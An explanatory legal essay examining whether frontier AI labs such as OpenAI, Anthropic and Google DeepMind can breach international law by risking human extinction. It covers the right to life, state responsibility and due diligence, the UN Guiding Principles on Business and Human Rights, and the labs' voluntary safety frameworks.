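# Can AI companies themselves breach international law by risking human extinction?

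## Why human-rights treaties bind states and not companies

States make international law to govern their dealings with one another and, since the mid-twentieth century, their treatment of the people under their power. Its human-rights branch protects individuals, above all their right to life, but the treaties that protect life place duties on governments rather than companies. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now develop the most capable AI models and are called frontier labs. Some of their leaders say the technology could lead to the death of all humans, a danger known as extinction risk.

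Whether an AI company can itself break international law by risking human extinction is open to argument. The orthodox view is that only states have the legal duty. Another view, set out in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, is that companies have a recognised responsibility that is not legally binding. The boldest view is that some rules already apply directly to companies or their executives.

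### What the heads of the labs have said

Whether a harm was foreseeable, and to whom, often matters in law, so the public statements of the labs' leaders are evidence. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he saw "a serious risk of a major attack" with biological weapons, with casualties potentially in the millions. On 12 September he called on AI firms to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026).

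Eleven days later Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, together with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that the meeting came amid warnings that AI systems could soon "slip beyond human control". Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both promised to slow the release of new models if they recognised a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier".

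These warnings are conditional. Amodei spoke of humanity as a whole and Altman of control, which is not quite the same as human extinction. Neither man conceded that his company owed anyone a legal duty. But after such statements, neither company could easily claim that it had never considered the danger.

### Treaties, custom and the subjects of international law

A treaty is a written agreement under international law, nearly always between states. Much like a contract, it binds only the states that ratify it.

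Customary international law has no founding text. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) requires a customary rule to rest on a widespread and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal right or obligation rather than habit. The practice must come from states or, in certain cases, from international organisations. The conduct of anyone else does not count towards it, though it may help in assessing what states do. Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit welcomed commitments from over 16 frontier AI companies to follow safety and security plans. Those commitments cannot become customary law by themselves, however many companies make them. Governments would have to start requiring such plans in the belief that international law obliged them to.

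A subject of international law is any person or body that can hold rights or duties under it directly. States are the main subjects, and only they have a general power to make the law, but non-state bodies can be subjects too. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, advised in the *Reparation for Injuries* case that the UN itself had legal personality, with rights and duties that differed from those of a state. But a body that can hold some rights or duties under international law does not necessarily hold all of them. A company may have rights under an investment treaty and still have no duties under a human-rights treaty.

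Four other terms are easy to confuse. Suppose a police officer shoots and kills a peaceful demonstrator. The state had an *obligation* not to kill her arbitrarily. Because it broke that obligation, it bears *responsibility*, which means that it must stop the wrong and repair it. *Liability* means that a particular person or body can face a sanction such as damages or prison. A national court may find the officer liable whatever happens to the state. *Enforcement* means making the state or the officer comply. Much international law binds states that nobody can compel, so a duty can exist even when no court can enforce it.

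A claim that a lab has broken international law by endangering humanity has to survive three questions:

1. Is there a rule of international law that binds this actor?
2. Does creating a risk break the rule, before any harm occurs?
3. Can any court or other body hear the case?

Whether a rule covers the risk of harm matters especially for extinction. A rule that applies only once the harm is complete is no use against extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim or decide it.

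### The right to life and who owes it

The main global treaty protecting the right to life is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Article 6 states that every human being has "the inherent right to life", that the law must protect this right, and that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The European, American and African human-rights treaties have similar articles. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, treats the right as customary law too, so that it also binds states outside those treaties.

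The ban covers only "arbitrary" deprivation of life. The Human Rights Committee, the panel of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, interprets the treaty in "general comments", which carry weight but are not themselves binding. *General comment No. 36* defines deprivation of life to include unintended harm that was "foreseeable and preventable", whether caused by an act or an omission. Strictly necessary force in self-defence is not arbitrary, but a killing that is unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate is arbitrary even if national law permits it.

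Extinction through AI would easily fail this test. Druzin and colleagues argue that no aim, whether medical research or national defence, could justify developing a technology if the unintended result was that humanity lost control of it and died out. A lab would have no defence under the substance of the rule, but it is protected because human-rights treaties place the duty on states.

The ban in Article 6, "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived" of life, does not specify whom it binds, so read alone it could apply to everyone. Article 2 places the duty on states: "Each State Party to the present Covenant undertakes to respect and to ensure" the rights of individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Lawyers call this duty vertical because the state owes it to the individual. A duty between private parties, such as a company and the people its product might kill, would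 be horizontal.

Paragraph 8 of the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) states that the obligations in Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bind states. They do not, as such, have "direct horizontal effect" in international law, meaning that they do not directly bind private parties, and the Covenant is no substitute for national criminal or civil law. A state may itself breach the Covenant if it fails to protect people from private parties, but the state is then responsible for that breach. The Committee also notes that the beneficiaries of the rights are individuals, and that the Covenant does not mention the rights of legal persons, such as companies.

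Two passages in the Covenant offer only weak support for the view that it binds companies. The preamble refers to the individual's "duties to other individuals" and responsibility to strive for the observance of the rights, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not normally create duties. Under Article 5, nothing in the treaty gives "any State, group or person" a right to destroy the rights of others. This stops a company from using the Covenant to justify destroying those rights, but does not make the company answerable under it.

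The complaint procedures also cover only states, so they can't be used against OpenAI. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* is a separate treaty that states may choose to join. If a state has joined, Article 1 allows the Committee to consider complaints from individuals who claim to be victims of a violation "by that State Party". States can also complain about one another if they have accepted that procedure.

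The Committee states in General comment No. 36 that a state may violate Article 6 of the Covenant even if a foreseeable threat to life kills nobody. If that standard applied to AI labs, the absence of a catastrophe so far would be no defence. But it applies to states parties, so a claim against a company under the Covenant fails because the company is not a party, before the question of risk is considered.

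### The case for keeping the duty on states

The orthodox view that human-rights treaties bind states and not companies is partly a leftover from an age when governments were the main threat to individuals, but there are better arguments for it than tradition.

One reason human-rights treaties bind states and not companies is consent. States bind themselves by ratifying a treaty, and their practice creates customary international law. OpenAI has ratified nothing and had no seat at the negotiations, so holding it to Article 6 would mean enforcing a promise that other parties made about their own conduct. Critics can reply that nobody consents individually to the criminal law either, and that states could write a treaty with duties for companies, as they arguably have in a few narrow fields. That reply is sound, but it shows only that states could bind AI companies. The wording of Article 2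 is good evidence that they did not do so in this treaty.

Another argument is that states are better able to perform the duties and easier to supervise. Under General Comment No. 31, a state must bring its laws into line with the Covenant, offer victims an effective remedy, investigate violations, bring those responsible to justice, pay compensation where appropriate and prevent a recurrence. A company has no legislature or courts with which to do most of this. A treaty body can also supervise a state more easily because the Covenant binds the state as a whole, at every level of government, whereas a corporate group can split up, merge or move its headquarters.

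The supervision argument is weaker for the ban on arbitrary killing than for the rest of the treaty, because no one needs a parliament to refrain from killing people. If human-rights law ever produces duties for companies, that ban is probably the easiest place to start.

Another worry is that if companies owed the duty as well, a government facing a complaint could blame the company. The Committee has already rejected a similar excuse within the state. A government may not escape responsibility by saying that another branch, such as the legislature or the courts, committed the act. In the AI debate, the nearest statement of the worry is a political appeal from the head of a company. In June 2026 Altman, the chief of OpenAI, urged the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, to "not cede responsibilities" to AI giants, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to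 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). As a legal matter, the worry seems overstated, since two parties can owe the same duty without either releasing the other.

Blame can also shift in the opposite direction, as it did at the Security Council meeting. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. The United States then opposed a global regulatory body. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reported. A state can protect life through national law without a global regulator. But Altman had told the G7 that OpenAI, as "an American company", would be governed by US law. If only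 states owe the duty, most of what international law can do about OpenAI depends on what the US government decides to require.

### No duty of precaution for private developers

Druzin and colleagues apply the orthodox view to extinction risk and conclude that private actors currently have no legal obligation under international human-rights law to take precautions against AI as an existential threat. Their conclusion carries more weight because they want international law to do a great deal about AI. They argue that states must act against the threat despite scientific uncertainty, and they find it logical for developers to have to prove their products safe before sale. They would have had good reason to argue that the right to life directly binds companies if they had seen a plausible way to do so.

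Their conclusion covers only human-rights law, and it rests on general doctrine, since they cite no case in which anyone has tried to hold a lab to Article 6. Related scholarship is also scarce. Vasilka Sancin, a professor of international law at Ljubljana, noted in *Agora* (2024) that there was no in-depth research into how AI and the right to life interact.

The authors find the state-only structure "increasingly out of place" given the rise of large technology companies that intend to develop AI, and they say it fails to capture where power now lies. They see some movement towards human-rights obligations for companies and think binding ones may come in time, but "that point has not been reached yet". Their criticism is fair, but it is an argument for changing the law. Under the General Assembly's conclusions, a customary rule has to come from what states do and accept as law, so it does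 not arise just because companies have power without matching duties.

Druzin and colleagues hold that the right to life directly binds state actors that design or use an AI system. The present rule is awkward because Article 6 would apply directly to a government laboratory but not to a private competitor that trained the same model with the same safeguards and exposed the same people to the same danger.

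## When a government answers for a private AI company

If only states owe the duty to protect life, a claim about a private lab's conduct must show that a government breached that duty. The claimant can argue that the lab's conduct counts as the state's own (attribution), or accept that the conduct was private and argue that the government failed to prevent the harm. Attribution will seldom work against the home state of a commercial lab. The second argument is far stronger, although courts developed it in cases about smelters, sea mines and carbon emissions rather than AI.

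### When a lab's conduct counts as the state's

The standard rules on attribution are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 but did not turn them into a treaty. International courts still apply many of them as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

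Under Article 5, a state answers for a company that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison, but only while the company acts in that role. Under Article 8, a state answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, it answers for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but the Court held that the United States would be responsible for their abuses only if it had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in question (quoted in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human-rights institute). The Court applied the same test to the Srebrenica massacre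 in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), requiring that Serbia had controlled the particular operation and not just had general influence over the Bosnian Serb forces.

None of these articles applies to a lab that raises private money, trains a model for paying customers and takes no instructions from any government. A licence, a tax break or a government contract for chatbots would not change that, because regulating or paying a company does not by itself give a state control over a particular training run.

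Suppose a defence ministry commissions a model for cyber operations, specifies its abilities and orders the lab to continue training after a failed safety test. The order would make that training run attributable to the state under Article 8, but not the lab's work on consumer products. The state could be at fault before anyone used the model. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that states incur responsibility if they fail to ensure, when developing or buying military AI, that it complies with their international obligations. She considers many of her arguments relevant to states' non-military use and regulation of AI too.

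The leading example of adopted conduct is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the Court held that this made the occupation an act of the state. A lab's conduct could likewise become a government's if the lab's model broke into a foreign power grid and the government announced that it would continue the intrusion. Praising the company as a national champion would be far from enough.

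Space law is much stricter. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It also requires states to authorise private operators and supervise them continuously. The United States therefore answers for an American company's satellite, and no one has to prove that it controlled the company. States could agree to the same rule for frontier AI labs, but they have not.

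### The state's own failure to prevent harm

In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide because it had influence over the killers and did not use it. The standard of care in such cases is state due diligence, meaning what a state must do to prevent harm by those under its jurisdiction.

The idea that a government can answer for a private company's harm goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible because a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), mines in Albanian waters had killed British sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who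 laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

Human-rights bodies have applied similar reasoning to the right to life. In General comment No. 36, the Human Rights Committee requires states to take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life from private persons and companies, including those whose conduct is not attributable to the state, as long as the measures do not impose a disproportionate burden. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a climate case brought by an association of older Swiss women. It found that Switzerland had failed to put an adequate regulatory framework in place, and that this violated the right to private and family life rather than the right to life.

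In 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice each issued an advisory opinion on climate change. According to Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025), the opinions make due diligence an objective test that leaves little to a government's discretion. Private actors' conduct does not have to be attributed to the state, because the state answers for its own failure to regulate. The International Court of Justice gave the example of a state "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions by private actors, in a passage excerpted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025).

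According to the text the United Nations published, the Court holds that a state must make its best efforts but need not guarantee the result. Those efforts may include legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, with enough vigilance to make them work. The standard becomes stricter as the risk of harm becomes greater or more urgent and as scientific knowledge advances.

The Court said little else about companies. In *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, van Asselt finds it rather restrained about the private sector compared with the Inter-American Court, which went further. According to a University of Auckland commentary, this restraint has the advantage of keeping attention on governments.

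As Columbia Law School notes, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence is not an obligation in itself but a measure of how well a state has performed some other obligation. For climate change, the Court could point to the Paris Agreement and to a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. No comparable treaty on frontier AI exists, so a claimant would have to rely on the right to life or on the older duty not to let one's territory be used to injure other states. This basis is weaker but still usable. An article in Just Security argues that most international rules are general or flexible enough to accommodate new technology.

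Whether a state can breach an obligation before any harm occurs depends on how the obligation is framed. In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. The climate obligations, by contrast, require conduct, so a state breaches them when it fails to take the required measures. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* notes that the Court required proof of causation for reparation but not for responsibility. A claimant who wanted better AI regulation rather than compensation would therefore do best to frame the case as a failure to regulate.

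### The UN human-rights office on AI

On 18 June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published report A/HRC/62/33, which applies due diligence directly to AI. According to García Salamanca in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the report's central claim is modest, namely that the standard is decades old and AI only makes it harder to apply. The High Commissioner argues that AI raises the threshold of state responsibility because models are opaque, their errors spread quickly across whole populations, they depend on vast amounts of data, and their supply chains cross many borders. A state answers for risks that it knows or ought to know about, so it cannot claim to be surprised by dangers that the scientific literature already documents.

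States must regulate private actors across the AI supply chain, including developers. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that, for riskier uses, supervisory authorities should be able to investigate and require independent audits. If a state cannot effectively reduce the risks, it should refrain from deploying a system or prohibit the use. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications as the settings where this applies.

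Those cases mostly involve a government using AI on people, which is quite different from a private company training a model that might escape control. The reasoning about foreseeable risk still applies. But the High Commissioner's report does not itself create law and, as García Salamanca points out, it recommends no binding way to make states comply.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest case that states must already regulate AI because of extinction risk. Their argument runs as follows:

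1. Experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but they generally accept that it is above zero.
2. Extinction would be irreversible, so a government that waited for proof might be unable to act on it.
3. The precautionary principle forbids states to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay in such cases. The principle began in environmental law, but it is now a general principle of international law and covers any existential risk to humanity.
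4. The right to life already obliges states to protect people against threats from others, as well as not to kill them.
5. Read together with the precautionary principle, that obligation extends to threats whose probability nobody can establish.
6. States must therefore regulate the development of AI so as to reduce the risk of extinction.

The fourth step is well established. The third and fifth do most of the work, and they are the easiest to dispute.

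*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, by Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton (2026), argues that the warnings from technology leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013. Governments could accept the paper's argument without accepting Druzin and colleagues' harder claim that governments' present inaction is unlawful.

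**The status of precaution.** Governments and scholars have argued for decades over whether the precautionary principle is binding law or a guide to policy. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal scope is still debated. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary law. The 2025 climate opinion treats precaution as one of several factors in deciding what due diligence requires, a more limited role than Druzin and colleagues give it. Their conclusion could still hold on that narrower basis. If a state must protect life with due diligence, and due diligence includes precaution, the state may have to act on an uncertain threat whether or not precaution is a general principle of law.

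*Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, shot the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police would have breached the right to life only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. Extinction risk fits that test badly because it threatens everyone, at an unknown date.

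The same court's decisions on dangerous activities fit a frontier AI lab better than the case about the teacher. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the danger. The Court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, taking into account the level of risk to life. This is harder to apply to AI because the danger of methane exploding was well known, whereas experts disagree on whether a model could cause extinction at all.

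Argentina argued in *Pulp Mills* (2010) that precaution required Uruguay to prove that a mill on their shared river was safe. The International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty between them but did not reverse the burden of proof. This casts doubt on García Salamanca's conclusion that the UN report effectively requires states to demonstrate that an AI system is safe to deploy. A government could adopt that rule for its own labs, but a state that sued the United States would probably still have to prove its case. It might have a better chance with a procedural claim. The court did not hold Uruguay liable for pollution, but it did find that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify Argentina properly about the mills.

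Some prominent researchers reject the apocalyptic claims about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long dismissed them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology and that drastic attempts to restrict it could make society less resilient. If they are right, precaution is also a reason to avoid some of the proposed restrictions.

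In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This does not settle the matter, because it shows only what the researchers consider possible, which is weaker than a forecast. AI also has no assessment with the standing of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports, which the International Court of Justice could rely on as an authoritative statement of climate science.

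A danger can still be foreseeable when people disagree about it. The White House's 2023 AI research plan acknowledged "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that the UN's human-rights chief wrote to states and AI developers about the technology in September 2026. A government could dispute how much it had to do, but it could hardly claim that it had not been told of the danger.

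### A low probability of disaster

In 2001 the International Law Commission also adopted articles on the Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, which cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm across a border as well as those with a high probability of causing significant harm. Under the articles, the state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It must also require prior authorisation for the activity, assess the danger and notify the states that may be affected.

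The articles cover disasters that probably won't happen, and a rough calculation shows why. A chemical plant with a 90% chance of killing 100 people in the next country has an expected toll of 90 deaths. An AI project with a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, has an expected toll of 82 million, although it would most likely harm no one. The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate, but even at one in a million the expected toll would be 8,200. Courts do not decide cases by calculating expected deaths, and if they did, any sufficiently terrible story could justify any restriction. The Commission's commentary guards against that with a test of what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known.

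The articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm through an activity's "physical consequences", which excludes the effects of monetary policy, for example. An engineered virus or a sabotaged power grid would do physical damage, but the activity here is training software. According to the commentary, stockpiling weapons does not in itself entail their use in war, although the stockpile might explode by accident. By analogy, the articles seem a poor fit for a terrorist's misuse of a model. A model that escaped during training and attacked physical systems would be closer to the exploding stockpile, but applying the articles even to that case would stretch the text.

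### What governments now require of the labs

If states do have a duty to regulate AI, their existing laws are evidence of whether they have met it. In early 2025, Druzin and colleagues found that no existing regime addressed AI as an existential threat. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, was adopted in May 2024 but did not specifically cover extinction.

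The picture has changed since, mainly in California and the EU:

- **United States:** California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and report serious safety incidents. They do not need a licence. Congress had passed no equivalent by the end of 2025.
- **European Union:** Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents. The Act gives the European Commission power to fine them from August 2026.
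- **United Kingdom:** Parliament had passed no law on frontier models by the end of 2025. The government's AI Security Institute tested them by agreement with the companies.
- **China:** Rules in force since August 2023 require security assessments and registration for many public generative AI services. They deal mostly with content.

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to reduce systemic risks, which can include loss of control, so Druzin and colleagues' criticism that it does not directly confront extinction now seems too harsh. The EU comes closest to the system of legislation and enforcement that the International Court of Justice described. The United States is more exposed because it has no federal statute. State laws can count towards meeting its international obligations, but the federal government answers for any gaps.

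### Where a case could go

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. The possible claims against the US and UK governments differ considerably.

| Forum | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee, complaint by an individual | Not available | Not available |
| Human Rights Committee, complaint by another state | Possible, but without a binding ruling | Possible, but without a binding ruling |
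| Regional human-rights body | Inter-American Commission, which makes recommendations | European Court of Human Rights, which gives binding judgments |
| International Court of Justice, case by another state | Only with US consent, for example in a treaty | Possible, subject to UK reservations |

The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but never joined the protocol that allows individual complaints. It also declared that the Covenant's main articles do not take effect in US courts without further legislation. In October 2017 it objected to the Human Rights Committee's draft of General comment No. 36, denying that its duties under the Covenant extended to people outside its territory and contesting the passages about private actors. Those objections matter because the Committee cannot impose its reading, and most of the people an American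 lab endangers live outside the United States.

A claim against the United Kingdom has better prospects because someone living there could take it to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the British courts. Standing and jurisdiction remain obstacles. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court let the association sue but held that the individual women did not qualify as victims, and it tied the association's standing to the special features of climate change. On the same day, it dismissed a claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries because the claimants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. Even a successful claimant would win a judgment only against the British government, which could regulate the work in London but not Alphabet's training runs in America.

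Other states might sue without having suffered any special injury if the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole (International Law Commission, 2001, Article 48). Those states would still need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* case. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could avoid that problem by asking the Court for an advisory opinion on what states must do about extinction risk from AI, as it did for climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether the duty exists.

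## What the UN Guiding Principles ask of an AI company

A claim against the US or British government would not hold OpenAI or Google DeepMind themselves responsible. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies directly, but they are soft law, an agreed standard that carries authority without being legally binding. A company can therefore fall short of them without breaking international law.

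### From the draft Norms to the Guiding Principles

The UN first considered a much stronger text. In August 2003 a panel of experts, the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, approved draft Norms that would have given companies many of the human-rights duties that states have, with UN monitoring and compensation for victims. In April 2004 its parent body, the Commission on Human Rights, declared that the draft had no legal standing and told the Sub-Commission not to do any monitoring under it. Anyone who argues that customary law binds AI companies to respect human rights has to explain why governments rejected the draft.

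In 2005 the UN Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to work out how to proceed. Ruggie (2011) recalled in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* that the Norms had set business against human-rights groups and won little support from governments. He dropped them and drafted principles that both sides could accept. The Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in June 2011 without a vote.

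The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* contains 31 principles under three pillars, "Protect, Respect and Remedy". States have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Ruggie used the word "duty" only for states. According to the introduction, none of the principles should be read as "creating new international law obligations".

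### The principles that matter for extinction risk

Principles 11 to 24 cover companies. The most relevant are these:

- **Principles 11 to 13:** A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. It should also try to prevent harm by its business partners that is directly linked to its products.
- **Principles 17 to 21:** It should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing actual and potential harms, acting on the findings, checking whether the measures work and reporting on them.
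- **Principle 22:** If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should provide a remedy or help to provide one.
- **Principle 23(c):** It should treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human-rights abuses as a legal compliance issue wherever it operates.
- **Principle 24:** If it cannot deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irremediable.

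Human rights due diligence is a process that a company runs, and it has little in common with state due diligence beyond the name. Because the process covers potential harms, a company can fail at it before anyone is harmed. The law professor Larry Catá Backer (2025) reads Principle 13 as putting prevention first, then mitigation, then remediation.

### A lab that expects some risk of extinction

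In *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2023), Amnesty International called on developers of generative AI to adopt due diligence under the Guiding Principles immediately. Suppose a lab announces that its next model carries a small chance of causing human extinction. Its due diligence would go roughly as follows.

**Assessment.** The lab should start assessing risks before training, because due diligence should begin as early as possible in a new activity. It would assess the danger to people rather than to its own finances, and bring in independent experts. It would repeat the assessment before each major decision, such as letting staff use the model or selling it. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has also called for human-rights impact assessments during the design and development of AI (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based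 on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*).

Principle 18 calls for meaningful consultation with the groups a project may affect, which here means all 8.2 billion people. No company can consult everyone directly, but where direct consultation is impossible, the official commentary accepts reasonable alternatives such as consulting independent experts and civil society. The lab might therefore turn to scientific academies, human-rights organisations and panels of randomly chosen citizens in several countries. It would have to listen to them, but it would not need anyone's consent and could go ahead even if everybody objected.

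**Mitigation.** Under the commentary to Principle 19, a company that may cause a harm should take the necessary steps to prevent it. If a lab has no safeguard that works, the principles can require it not to train or release the model. The lab's best reply is that Principle 17 allows for mitigation as well as prevention, and that it has cut the risk from, say, 5% to 1%. There is some room for this reply, because no principle sets an acceptable level of risk. But it is weak when what remains is a 1% chance that everyone dies, because extinction is the most severe harm possible in scale, scope and irremediable character, the three measures of severity in the commentary to Principle 14.

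An AI lab could not defend itself by pointing to the diseases its model might cure, since under the commentary to Principle 11 good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights. Nor would the lab be excused because a less careful rival would build the same model anyway. But a standard that applies to each company separately has limits, because a lab that stopped alone might reduce the total risk very little.

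**Legal compliance.** Principle 23(c) asks companies to treat the risk of gross human rights abuses as a legal compliance issue, which would put the decision before the lab's lawyers and board. "Gross" abuses have no agreed definition, and the usual examples, such as genocide, slavery and torture, are deliberate. Accidental extinction therefore doesn't fit the term easily, though that would be a poor defence for a lab to rely on.

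**Disclosure.** Under Principle 21, a company whose operations pose risks of severe harm should report formally and give outsiders enough information to judge its response. An AI company should publish its estimate of the risk, the reasons for that estimate, its safeguards, and the test results that would make it stop. It could withhold genuine trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

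### What the labs have promised

Google has publicly committed to upholding the Guiding Principles. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have made an equivalent commitment. The responsibility applies to every company whether or not it has made one, so the main effect of a public commitment is that critics can quote it.

Some support for using human-rights standards comes from inside the industry. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, recommend well-established international human-rights standards as a basis for responsible AI, with risk assessments adapted to the technology.

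The labs have made more specific promises about safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the 16 companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises the commitments as three outcomes that companies should achieve. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Similarly, under the G7's voluntary principles for developers of advanced AI, as published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights".

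The three labs do this through their own frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under each one, the lab lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, tests its models for them and adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required a pause in training if security fell short of the required level. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but the Guiding Principles contain no exception for competition.

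In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology in March 2025 (CDT 2025), civil-society groups complained that all but one of the industry frameworks they discussed failed to address human rights meaningfully. Their concerns were discrimination and child sexual abuse material rather than extinction. On extinction, the frameworks are more useful than the Guiding Principles because they specify what to test for. Their weakness is that the company sets the threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it and can rewrite the policy, while the people who bear the risk have no part in these decisions.

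### How well the principles fit extinction

The UN human-rights office's 2012 guide to companies' human-rights responsibilities gives severity more weight than probability. Ordinary corporate risk management instead multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, which may lead a company to dismiss a remote catastrophe. Under the guide, a low probability might affect the order in which a lab deals with its risks, but it would not justify ignoring one that could kill everyone.

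The responsibility also extends beyond national law and applies whether or not a government meets its own obligations. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI would be governed by US law, but complying with that law is not enough to meet the responsibility. If Congress requires nothing, the Guiding Principles still call for an assessment, safeguards and a public report.

The remedy pillar is useless after extinction. Even for ordinary harm from AI, present corporate and regulatory frameworks rarely guarantee an effective remedy, according to the *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Principle 24 already gives priority to preventing irremediable harm. But the fear of paying compensation, which makes many companies careful about other harms, does not deter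 them from risking extinction.

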